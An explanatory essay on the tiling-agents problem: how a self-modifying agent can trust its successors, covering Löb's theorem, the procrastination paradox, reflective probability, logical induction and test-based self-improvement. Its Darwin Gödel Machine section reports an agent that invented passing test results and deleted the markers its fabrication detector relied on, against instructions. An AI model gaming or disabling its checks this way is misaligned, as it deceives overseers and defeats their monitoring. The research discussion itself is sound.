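An agent with the 2015 compensation builds unsafe successors because it gains nothing from building safe ones. An agent that does want a safe successor still has to find out whether it has built one. Much of the work on this problem comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, under the name "tiling". LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* uses the word for an agent that builds agents like itself, which in turn build more. *Seeking Collaborators*, a project description, gives a more exact definition, in which a set of properties tiles if, whenever an agent and its successor both have them, no self-modification will change them.

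### Why the agent must trust its successor's proofs

Suppose an agent runs a warehouse and moves a crane only after proving that the move will hurt nobody. It considers replacing itself with a faster program. It can't check every move the new program will make, because it would have to solve in advance every problem that program will face, which would make the program unnecessary. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares about this difficulty, which they call Vingean reflection.

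The agent can still read the new program's code, and may be able to prove from it that the new program also moves the crane only after proving that the move will hurt nobody. But the agent needs to conclude that the new program will in fact hurt nobody, and this follows only if what the new program proves is true. To approve the new program, the agent must therefore prove from its own axioms that the new program's axioms are sound, meaning that everything provable from them is true.

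*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but not fully trusted component called the suggester. The suggester may propose a different action if it also supplies a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the fallback action if it finds a mistake. Anyone who believes the axioms used in the proof can see that the agent never does worse, on average, than its fallback.

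The model treats rewriting the code as an action like any other, and leaving the code alone as a rewrite into an identical program. To justify a rewrite, the agent needs proofs that it will install the new program, that the new program's fallback is at least as good as its own, and that the new program's axioms are sound. The agent may well be able to establish the first two by studying its surroundings. Soundness is harder, and a consistent agent can't prove it if the new program uses the same axioms as the agent.

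### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem about any sufficiently strong set of axioms, T. For any statement φ, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T already proves φ. Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for whole numbers, is strong enough, and so is ZFC, the usual axioms for mathematics as a whole.

Suppose the warehouse agent could prove "if my axioms prove that this move will hurt nobody, then it will hurt nobody". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that the move will hurt nobody without looking at the crane. The same would be true of every other move, including dropping a crate on a worker. Fallenstein and Soares point out that in their model, an agent that trusted its own axioms could prove that the new program's fallback was the worst possible policy.

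The proof is short. Here □φ means "T proves φ". If T proves φ, it also proves □φ, because checking a proof is mechanical. T also proves the general form of this rule, □φ → □□φ, and it proves that □(φ → ψ) and □φ together imply □ψ. Suppose now that T proves □φ → φ.

1. Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ", or □L → φ.
2. T therefore proves L → (□L → φ), and also that it proves this, so it gets □L → (□□L → □φ).
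3. T proves □L → □□L, so it gets □L → □φ.
4. Combined with the assumption □φ → φ, this gives □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is equivalent to L. T has now proved L, so it also proves □L.
6. From □L and □L → φ, T gets φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent theory of this strength proves its own consistency.

An agent that acts only on proofs of safety can't approve a successor with the same axioms by reasoning that whatever the successor proves safe is safe, even if the successor is obviously safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

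Fallenstein and Soares show that the obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it proves that rewriting is better than carrying on. Such a machine can't prove its own axioms consistent, so it can't prove that a new machine using them is trustworthy. A second problem is that carrying on means remaining a Gödel machine, possibly an inconsistent one. An inconsistent machine can prove anything, so it might find a "proof" that leads it to adopt the best possible policy. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

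### Weaker axioms in each generation

The simplest way around this obstacle is to let the successor use weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that T₀ is sound, let T₂ be T₁ plus axioms stating that T₁ is sound, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can prove that T₆ is sound, so it can build a successor that uses T₆.

An agent at level 5 gets five generations of successors, and the last one, at level 0, can't approve anything by this argument. In this model, leaving the code alone counts as a rewrite, so even an agent that never changes its code drops one level each time it acts on such a proof.

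Starting at a higher level only delays the end of the chain of successors. Logicians can define a level ω above all the finite levels, and an agent there could build a successor at level one million or one billion. But it has to pick a particular level, and only finitely many successors can follow from there. The chain also ends if it starts at any other infinite level, because the levels are ordinals and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever.

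The successors also lose mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new heads after each cut. The player eventually wins, however badly they play. PA proves this for each height of monster separately but can't prove the general statement, while PA plus axioms stating that PA is sound can. An agent that moves from the stronger axioms to PA can therefore no longer prove some true and quite concrete facts.

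### Trust that never runs out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also tried a list of theories that goes the other way, in which T₀ proves the soundness of T₁, T₁ proves the soundness of T₂, and so on forever. No theory in the list proves its own soundness, so Löb's theorem doesn't obviously apply.

The obvious version is still inconsistent. Raising every index in a T₀ proof by one gives a T₁ proof, and T₀ proves that this always works. T₀ also asserts that T₁ is sound, so it proves that any statement of ordinary arithmetic provable in T₀ is true. By Löb's theorem, T₀ then proves every statement of ordinary arithmetic, including the false ones.

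The repair codes proofs as numbers and has Tₙ state that Tₙ₊₁ is sound unless n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. For any particular n, a mechanical check within Tₙ removes the condition. But PA can't prove that no number codes such a proof, because that would prove ZFC consistent, so the trick of raising the indices no longer works. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proved that the resulting theories are consistent.

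These theories achieve this, but they also prove a false statement. If the condition held for every n, the index-raising argument would produce a contradiction, so T₀ proves that the condition fails for some n. T₀ therefore proves that ZFC is inconsistent, which makes T₀ a poor starting theory for a capable agent.

### The button nobody presses

An agent that trusts an endless line of successors can end up with a false belief about set theory, which may seem harmless if the agent runs a warehouse. It can also go wrong in a much more ordinary way, known as the procrastination paradox.

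Suppose a new agent takes over every day, forever, and they all want a certain button to be pressed someday, no matter when. Each agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it.

Monday's agent reasons that Tuesday's agent will either press the button or leave it alone because it has proved that somebody will press it later. Monday's agent trusts Tuesday's proofs, so it concludes that somebody will press the button in either case, and leaves it alone. Tuesday's agent reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and so on, so nobody ever presses the button.

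Suppose instead that every agent uses ZFC and so can't trust the next one. The agents are identical, so "somebody will press it later" amounts to "an agent like me presses the button". Each agent presses the button exactly when ZFC can't prove that statement, which makes the statement a version of Gödel's sentence, true because ZFC can't prove it. So Monday's agent presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox, and they warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. Their dilemma is that an agent with too little trust in its successors can't make obviously safe changes, while one with too much can justify putting off an important task forever.

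*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that covers every list of the kind in the previous section. If every theory in an infinite list extends PA and proves the soundness of the next, then none of them has the ordinary whole numbers as a model, so each one proves something false about those numbers.

The button gives a proof, provided that arithmetic can describe the series. The agent on day n uses Tₙ. If the agent on day n+1 doesn't press the button, then Tₙ₊₁ proves that somebody will press it later. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, so Tₙ proves that somebody will press the button after day n, and the agent on day n leaves it alone. This is true for every n, so nobody presses the button, and every theory in the series has proved a false statement. The theories can still be consistent, because their axioms hold in nonstandard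 models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. In such a model somebody does press the button, on a day with one of the extra numbers.

In the forum discussion of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one participant questions whether the paradox shows a problem that needs solving. The participant argues that the agents' reasoning is invalid because it has an inductive step but no base case. If the universe lasts 100 days, the last agent has no successor and must press the button, and the agent on day 99 is right to rely on it. The participant adds that the first agent could build a countdown into its successors. The participant is right about why the reasoning fails, but a countdown is a form of the descending hierarchy, so it allows only a limited number of generations. To avoid the paradox without a countdown, an agent must restrict its trust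 in some other way.

### Goals that can fail only on a particular day

One such restriction limits what the agent trusts its successor about. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (2013) builds an endless series of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory Tₙ is PA plus the axiom that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent unless n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. The condition is the same as before, but the axiom guarantees less, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements. Fallenstein's note and Yudkowsky's were among those that MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) announced after a workshop that December.

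If the world is computable, consistency is enough to guarantee that when Tₙ₊₁ proves something never happens, it never happens. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proved that nobody will ever destroy the world, but somebody was going to destroy it on day 5,000. Tₙ₊₁ could also prove that the world ends then, by calculating what happens up to that day, so it would be inconsistent.

An agent that uses Tₙ can therefore approve a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁, which can approve one that uses Tₙ₊₂, without limit, as long as the agents' goal is to avoid something. Each theory proves slightly less than the one before, but Fallenstein shows that from some point on, all of them have the same strength on the scale that logicians use to compare theories. Even for this limited kind of trust, each Tₙ has to prove the consistency of a different theory because, by Gödel's theorem, a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency.

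The button goal doesn't have this form. No single day can show that "somebody will press the button" is false, since an agent that hasn't pressed it yet may still do so tomorrow. An agent using Fallenstein's theories therefore has no general reason to trust a successor's proof of such a statement. The theories also avoid the paradox, because they are sound. If every agent left the button alone, the first agent would have proved the false statement that somebody will press it, and a sound theory proves only true statements.

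Fallenstein and Soares extended the result to many goals that don't look like avoidance. Suppose an agent's reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The agent wants to show that a new program will earn at least as much as the old one. If the new program earns nothing in the first two steps, it can earn at most 1/4 from then on. If the old program would have earned a full reward at the first step, worth 1/2, then the new one has definitely fallen behind after two steps. Whenever the new program is worse, a finite calculation is enough to show it. "The new program is at least as good" therefore means "the new program never definitely falls behind", which is the kind of statement Fallenstein's theories can handle.

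*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) gives a similar proof for environments that the agent describes by a causal graph, a diagram of which events influence which. These theorems let agents tile without limit, but they cover only goals for which any failure shows up after some finite time. An agent that cares equally about every future day may have goals that the theorems don't cover.

### A counter with an unknown value

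Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also restricted trust through a method they called parametric polymorphism. It adds to a theory a symbol, k, that stands for a whole number the axioms don't specify. Under the new axioms, if k is greater than 0 and the theory proves φ, then φ is true with k − 1 in place of k. All the agents use the same theory, so no generation has weaker axioms than the one before.

The theory is consistent whatever number k stands for. If k is 0, the new axioms are vacuously true. Suppose all the axioms hold when k is 7. Then everything the theory proves is true when k is 7. When k is 8, the new axioms state that everything the theory proves is true with 7 in place of k, which we have just shown. The same argument leads from any number to the next.

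For example, suppose the warehouse agent has to prove on day 10 that nobody will get hurt up to day 10 + k. Its successor starts on day 11 and acts only on proofs that nobody will get hurt up to day 11 + k. When the agent relies on the successor's proof, it has to replace k with k − 1, which gives day 11 + (k − 1), or day 10 + k, as required. If k is 0, the agent only has to prove that nobody will get hurt on day 10, which it can check directly. It therefore approves a successor that uses the same axioms, and that successor can approve its own successor in the same way.

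The design leaves the meaning of k unexplained. From outside the theory, we can see that k may be as large as we like, but the agent can't prove that k is at least 1. It is hard to say what it would mean for an agent to believe such a theory about the world. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered it as a technical advance, not as a realistic set of beliefs.

The counter also makes the agent too cautious about goals that require doing something. Suppose the agents have to prove that somebody will press the button within k days. No agent can rule out that k is 0, which would mean somebody has to press it today, so the first agent presses it at once. That avoids the paradox, but it also means an agent couldn't leave the button until tomorrow even if it had a perfectly reliable successor.

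| Axioms the agents use | How many harmless rewrites they can approve | What happens to the button |
|---|---|---|
| ZFC in every generation | None | The first agent presses it |
| Levels 7 down to 0 | Seven | The agent at level 0 presses it on day 8 |
| Each theory proves the next one sound | No limit | Nobody presses it |
| Each theory proves the next one consistent | No limit, for goals of avoiding something | Somebody presses it |
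| One theory with a counter | No limit, for goals of avoiding something | The first agent presses it |

### Accepting something weaker than a proof of safety

Some escapes keep the axioms the same and relax the standard that an action has to meet. For example, an agent might approve an action if it is safe, or if there is a proof that it meets this very standard. The agent then seems to need only a proof that somebody will eventually find a proof of safety. But by definition, if the theory proves that an action meets the standard, the action does meet it. The theory can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it proves that every action meets the standard, and the agent would approve anything.

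The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed a different standard in 2013, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. He adds a symbol for "assertible" to PA and claims that any such system, if it proves only true statements of arithmetic, effectively verifies its own soundness. His axioms for assertibility avoid the law of excluded middle, the rule that every statement is either true or false. His system proves that the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" is false, but can prove only that if the sentence were assertible, a contradiction would be assertible too.

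This keeps the system consistent only as long as it has no proof that contradictions are never assertible. So an agent can learn that its successor's safety is assertible and still be unable to conclude that the successor is safe. If it acts on assertibility alone, the button problem returns. Suppose that whatever is true is assertible, and that whatever follows from assertible statements is assertible. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's will either press the button or leave it because a later press is assertible. Either way, it is assertible that somebody will press the button, so today's agent leaves it alone. Every later agent does the same, so the button is never pressed, even though the system is consistent.

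### A program that has to accept chocolate

The forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reduces the problem to a small model. A program is given one of two questions. Either it is asked "Would you like some chocolate?" or it is shown the code of another program and asked whether it accepts that program as its successor. A program is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, every program it accepts says yes to chocolate, every program those accept says yes to chocolate, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. Each program can find out whether PA proves any given statement.

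A program can win by saying yes to chocolate and refusing all successors, but then it can never improve. It can also win by accepting only exact copies of itself, but then it would reject a copy with a renamed variable.

The natural rule is to say yes to chocolate and accept a successor if PA proves that it is a winner. A program with this rule wins but refuses itself, which is the simplest form of the Löbian obstacle. If the program is a winner, it doesn't accept any program that says no to chocolate, so PA doesn't prove that such a program is a winner. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so PA must be consistent. A proof in PA that our program is a winner would therefore give a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

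Another rule is to accept a successor if PA proves "if I am a winner, then it is a winner too". A program with this rule accepts itself, but it also accepts Bad. Suppose PA proved that the program accepts Bad. Then PA would prove that the program is a loser, so it would also prove "if I am a winner, then Bad is a winner", because the first half is false. The program would then accept Bad. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves that the program accepts Bad, then the program accepts Bad". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the program accepts Bad, so the program does accept Bad.

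The post solves this by counting generations. A program loses in one step if it says no to chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that says no to chocolate, and so on. The proposed program says yes to chocolate, and it accepts a successor if PA proves that, for every n, if the program itself can't lose in n steps, neither can the successor.

The program accepts itself, and it is a winner as long as PA is sound. It accepts chocolate, so it can't lose in one step, and neither can any successor it accepts. So it can't lose in two steps, and neither can its successors, and so on. PA can't prove that the program is a winner, for the same reason as before. But the program doesn't need that proof, because it only checks that a successor is no closer to losing than the program itself.

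Wei, a reader, suggested another rule: accept a successor if PA proves that it says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that the current program would accept. This also works, but no successor can accept a program that its predecessor would have rejected. James Payor returns to the model in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) and reports that basic tiling seems to work if the program proves that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. He adds that the idea is old and that he expects the result to be brittle.

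Counting generations works because a chain of programs that loses at chocolate does so in some particular generation. If the goal were instead to press a button, a chain in which each program left the pressing to the next would not have lost after any finite number of steps. Every program would pass the test, but the button would never be pressed.

### How much depends on acting only on proofs

Löb's theorem and Gödel's theorem apply to any theory that has the three properties used in the proof above, whether or not an agent uses it. Some weaker systems of arithmetic can prove their own consistency because they lack something basic, such as a proof that any two numbers have a product. The theorem about endless series of theories covers every describable series that extends PA, and like the other two theorems it does not refer to actions, goals or safety.

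The Löbian obstacle needs more assumptions because it concerns an agent that acts only on a proof of safety and wants a successor with the same axioms. A reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Consolidated public reviews*, discussing software that checks proofs about its own updates, notes that Gödel's theorems don't stop a sound system from checking proofs in a slightly different logic. The chocolate program drops a different assumption by accepting a successor that is provably no worse than itself.

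*Self-referential theories* (2020) recalls that an idealized machine that knows only true things can't know both that it is truthful and what its own code is. William Reinhardt conjectured, and Timothy Carlson proved, that it can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, without knowing which. This way out is of little use to an agent that writes its successor, because the agent knows the successor's code and, if the successor is a copy, its own.

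*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs, although he didn't show that such agents tile. This makes the obstacle look like a fault of one way of modelling agents, but it could still matter for the most important decisions. Fallenstein and Soares accept that a realistic agent wouldn't reason about the physical world by formal proof, but they expect a self-improving agent to use something like it whenever it needs to be very sure about a piece of code.

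The procrastination paradox depends less on proof. The informal argument needs only an endless line of agents, a goal with no deadline, and enough trust in the next agent's reasoning. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that replaces proofs with probabilities to get around the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it runs into the paradox in almost the same form.

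## Trust in successors without proof

An agent that reasons with probabilities only has to expect its successor's conclusions to be reliable, not prove that they are true. But it then needs probabilities for statements about its own probabilities, or about those of a successor that reasons in the same way, and self-reference causes problems there too.

### What a system can believe about its own probabilities

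In 1936 the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive language can define "true" for all of its own sentences, because it would then contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true". Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a way around this in a 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) excerpts the main claim, that a language can contain its own subjective probability function, P, even though it can't contain its own truth predicate.

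However, the system can't know its own probabilities exactly. Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explains why with the sentence G, "you assign this statement a probability less than 30%". Suppose the system always knew the exact probability it gave to G. If that was below 30%, it would know that G was true and have to give it 100%. If it was 30% or more, it would know that G was false and have to give it 0%.

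Christiano and colleagues therefore let the system know its own probabilities to within any margin above zero. Their reflection principle states that if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1. The system can then give G a probability of 30% and be certain that this probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%. It assigns a 30% probability to the figure being slightly under 30%, the same probability it gives G.

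The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that such a system exists, but it does not show how to compute one. Yudkowsky warned that the result did not yet resolve the Löbian obstacle, because nobody had a computable version or a worked example of an agent modifying itself. He also recalled that the four had spent a week at a workshop proving that version after version of the idea failed.

### The next impossibility result

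The system obeys the reflection principle. An agent that relies on a successor of the same design also needs to believe that the successor's probabilities obey the principle and are coherent, meaning that they follow the ordinary laws of probability. A forum post, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, proves that this belief is impossible. If a system's probabilities are coherent and obey the principle, the system must assign probability zero to the statement that they do both.

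The sentence G, which says that P(G) is under 30%, shows why the system can't be certain of the principle. Suppose the system is certain of it, and assumes that P(G) is under 30%. By the principle, it would then be certain of G, so P(G) would be 100%. This contradicts the assumption, so the system concludes that P(G) isn't under 30%. That makes G false, so the system gives G a probability of 0%. But 0% is under 30%, so by the principle the system is also certain of G, which is a contradiction.

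The post's author had hoped to build a system that assigned some probability to its own reflection principle and gained more self-knowledge by conditioning on it. The theorem rules this out, although a weaker principle might still work. In the comments, one reader suggested allowing a fixed margin of error. Others recalled an argument that a small enough margin also fails, but thought it needed checking.

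The procrastination paradox returned as well. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) mentions a technical report by Fallenstein on procrastination in probabilistic logic, and *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a similar argument for a later construction that grew out of Christiano's logic. Suppose each agent presses the button unless it is certain that a later agent will. If there were any doubt that somebody would press it on day 5 or later, there would be at least as much doubt about day 6 or later, so the agent on day 5 would press it, and there would be no doubt after all. The same is true of every day, so each agent is certain that a later one will press the button, which allows all of them to leave it alone.

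A system can assign probability zero to a press on each particular day and still be certain that a press will happen on some day. The laws of probability allow this because, for logical sentences, they constrain only finite combinations.

Probabilities that obey the principle can also lead to bad choices. A reader of Yudkowsky's post described an agent that can choose between $5 and a gamble. The gamble pays $10 if a certain sentence is false and nothing if it is true. The sentence states that the agent gives it a probability below 10%. The agent gives it exactly 10%, so the gamble is worth $9 on average. But suppose the agent is already certain that it will take the $5. The principle doesn't restrict what it believes would follow from an action it is sure it won't take, so it may believe that the sentence would probably be true if it gambled. It then takes the $5, which confirms its prediction.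 The reader concluded from this counterexample that the agent needs some further condition on its beliefs.

### A market in unproved statements

Logical induction is a method, which a computer could in principle run, for reasoning about statements whose truth is already settled but which the reasoner hasn't had time to work out, such as whether the trillionth digit of π is a 7. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, summarizes their longer paper, *Logical Induction* (2016).

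The usual defence of the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. As Demski and colleagues explain, this argument assumes a bookmaker who sees every logical consequence of what the bettor believes. No computer could avoid sure losses against such a bookmaker, so logical induction requires only that the reasoner not be easy to exploit.

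Each sentence is a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Over time, a theorem prover settles more and more sentences. A trader is any program that can decide in polynomial time what to buy and sell. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

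Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "the next digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents. If about one digit in ten is a 7, a trader who sold one share a day would take in 15 cents and pay out 10 on average. The profit would grow without limit, so a logical inductor has to bring the price down towards 10 cents.

Similar reasoning leads to self-trust. Roughly, if a logical inductor assumes that it will later give a sentence a probability of at least 90%, its probability for that sentence conditional on this is already about 90% or more. If it sold the conditional bet for 60 cents today, a trader could buy it and sell the shares once the price reached 90 cents. The inductor also learns from experience to trust the axioms of its own theorem prover, because bets on a contradiction keep losing. Gödel's second theorem doesn't prevent this, since the inductor never proves that the axioms are consistent.

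This kind of self-trust holds only in the limit. The criterion allows traders to make limited profits, so the inductor may make any finite number of mistakes, of any size, before its prices settle. Demski and colleagues point out that its early beliefs can be almost anything. An agent deciding on day 100 whether to replace itself therefore has no guarantee about its beliefs that day.

Goals without a deadline also remain a problem. If nobody ever presses the button, a share in "somebody will press the button someday" never pays out, but the theorem prover may never show that it is worthless. A trader who sells it at 99 cents can't be sure of a profit, so the criterion doesn't force the price down. A line of agents that each wait while the price is above 98 cents could wait forever.

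Finally, logical induction gives an agent beliefs but no rule for choosing actions. Demski and colleagues want to combine it with a decision rule that weighs every belief state the agent might reach. But at any moment the inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all of those prices is far longer than any sentence on the list, so it has no price. Demski and Martín Soto added conditions that made a version of the rule possible, but that version was not very good and didn't lead to a tiling theorem.

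### Agents with no wish to rewrite themselves

Demski and colleagues study tiling for agents that maximize expected utility. They say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify the other, it wouldn't prefer to do so. The two may be the same agent at different times.

Many agents don't trust themselves in this sense. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay has an expected gain of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. But after heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that judges by its current information refuses. Before the toss, such an agent would want to rewrite itself into one that pays.

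Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this conflict. The agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything, so it pays. Demski and colleagues prove three theorems about such agents, though they describe the proofs as mathematical sketches. All three theorems assume a fair world, one that rewards an agent for what it does and not for how it came to do it.

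In Theorem 1, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations in a single calculation. It never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for any plan that includes self-modification, an equally good plan produces the same behaviour without it. But such an agent never has to trust a later decision, and no real agent could plan everything at once. In Theorem 2, the agent decides as situations arise, and the theorem assumes that its separate decisions fit together well. Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with this either, because the trust follows almost directly from the assumption.

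In Theorem 3, the agent reasons about a later choice that it can't yet predict. Suppose a warehouse robot will choose tomorrow between a north route worth 9 and a south route worth 6, and it can rewrite its code today to force itself to go north. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that it will miscalculate tomorrow and go south, leaving the choice open is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.7, so it would give up as much as 0.3 to force the choice. The theorem excludes such doubts by assuming that the robot expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best option. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next move in chess will be before you know what it is.

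The theorem has four other assumptions:

- A rewrite changes the agent's response to only one situation, and can't force further rewrites.
- Forcing a response through a rewrite is worth the same as giving that response freely.
- The response that looks best on its own is still best when the agent coordinates it with its response to another situation.
- The agent knows that it follows updateless decision theory, though not what the theory will recommend.

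Demski and colleagues call the limits on rewriting severe. They expect to weaken these limits but not remove them, because an agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change to itself, so it can't learn from experience whether the change was good. The proof also requires the agent to have sound expectations about its own expectations. Christiano's logic could supply these, but nobody can compute it.

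### Learning to trust a later choice

An unsigned manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption about the later choice, first by allowing a margin of error ε. If the agent expects its later choice to fall short of the best option by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold exactly, the agent never prefers a rewrite by more than ε. The robot that expected to lose 0.3 would give up at most 0.3 to force its choice.

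The agent then reduces the error by learning. The manuscript uses a type of learner that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer described in 2023, which tests hypotheses, each made up of a recommended action and a promised reward. If the agent faces the same choices many times, its average error shrinks to zero, and so does its average preference for rewriting itself.

An agent's average error can shrink to zero even though it keeps making large errors. Suppose it makes an error of size 1 only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After 1,000 rounds it has made ten errors, for an average of 0.01, and after a million rounds it has made twenty, for an average of 0.00002. If the agent can't undo a rewrite, a single error at the wrong time can do lasting damage.

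The manuscript keeps the limits on rewriting and the fairness assumption. It also relies on extra coherence conditions for logical inductors, which Demski and colleagues had only conjectured would be enough. Beyond these, it offers three ways to finish the proof:

- The agent's response in one situation is no evidence about its response in another.
- The action the agent actually takes in one situation is the best one there, whatever it does in the other. The agent can learn whether this holds, but it may settle into behaviour that isn't the best overall.
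- The agent commits itself to trying every combination of responses infinitely often, though more and more rarely. It then needs no assumption about how the situations are related.

The third option gives the strongest guarantee, but an agent that acts only once can't use it, and it is a bad idea if one of the combinations would wreck the warehouse. The proofs also assume that the agent and its modified version share a single set of prices. The manuscript leaves open the case of a successor with its own logical inductor, which would include most programs an agent might build from scratch.

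### Testing instead of proof

A simpler approach for engineers is to build the successor and test it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with coding benchmarks. The system begins with one coding agent, a program built around a language model. In each round it picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it still works and can edit code.

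After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On the Polyglot benchmark, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other things, the agents had learned to replace single lines of a file instead of rewriting all of it, and to make several attempts and pick the best. The gains carried over when Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer model, with which the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best one 59.5%.

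The system avoids the Löbian obstacle because no agent has to prove anything about its successor. But passing a test shows only that the successor can pass that test, and Zhang and colleagues recorded an agent gaming one. The language model sometimes wrote that it had run a program and that all the checks had passed, when it had run nothing. Zhang and colleagues rewarded agents for fixing this problem. To detect it, they put special markers in the logs of real program runs. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a log.

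One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications by deleting the code that wrote the markers the detector looked for, although it had been instructed not to change them. The model could then go on inventing results undetected. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by actually inventing fewer results. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and report that such gaming was more common when they didn't. The case shows that this test can be fooled, but other tests may be harder to fool.

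A more general result concerns agents that can change what they are able to learn. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) reports that in 2025 Wang and colleagues found a conflict between improving performance and staying able to learn. Modifications that raise an agent's score can destroy the conditions under which good results on a sample carry over to new cases. Guarantees that apply to any kind of data still hold only if the capacity of all the models the agent could turn itself into (roughly, how many different patterns they can fit) has a fixed limit.

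Capacity matters because the more programs an agent tests, the more likely it is that one passes by luck. A program that guesses at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of answering all ten yes-or-no questions on a test correctly. If an agent tries 1,000 such programs, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 62%. Ten questions are therefore a good test of a single program but a weak test of the best of 1,000.

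### Modifications with a certificate

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) addresses the problem of repeated testing. If an agent tries 20 useless modifications and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Sengupta's design sets a single fixed error budget for all modifications. Each accepted change uses part of the budget, and the system issues a certificate recording the decision so that people can check it later.

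The tests are also valid however often the system looks at the results. Each test works like a bet against the claim that a modification doesn't help. If the claim is right, a $1 stake at fair odds has at most a 5% chance of ever growing to $20. The system can therefore check the stake after every task and accept the modification if the stake reaches $20.

But these guarantees come from settings in which the learner doesn't influence its own data. A self-modifying agent produces the data it learns from, and sometimes also the tests. Sengupta treats the claim that the guarantees still hold for such an agent as an open conjecture. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) avoids part of the problem by assuming that the tasks users bring don't depend on which version of the agent they get.

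The design changes only the instructions and tools around its central language model and a small component that steers the model, so the tests can only select among things the model already does. If the model sometimes solves a type of problem, the tests can favour versions of the design that solve it more often, but if it always fails in the same way, the tests have no better version to choose.

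Sengupta tried the system on 52 SWE-bench tasks. With it, one model solved 28 instead of 24 and another 34 instead of 29, but the choice of model made the largest difference. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the gain may be luck. Sengupta also left out the statistical test for changes to the instructions and tools because it took too long, so the gains are not evidence that this test works.

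### Keeping part of the system fixed

In both systems, something outside the agent's control decides which changes to keep. Zhang and colleagues suggest making this permanent by including a part that can evaluate and stop the rest of the system but that the system can't modify. The idea also makes sense for agents that rely on proof, whose axioms get weaker with each generation because every agent has to approve the next one. A permanent judge with slightly stronger axioms could approve any number of successors with the same weaker axioms, since none of them would have to approve another and the judge itself would have no successor.

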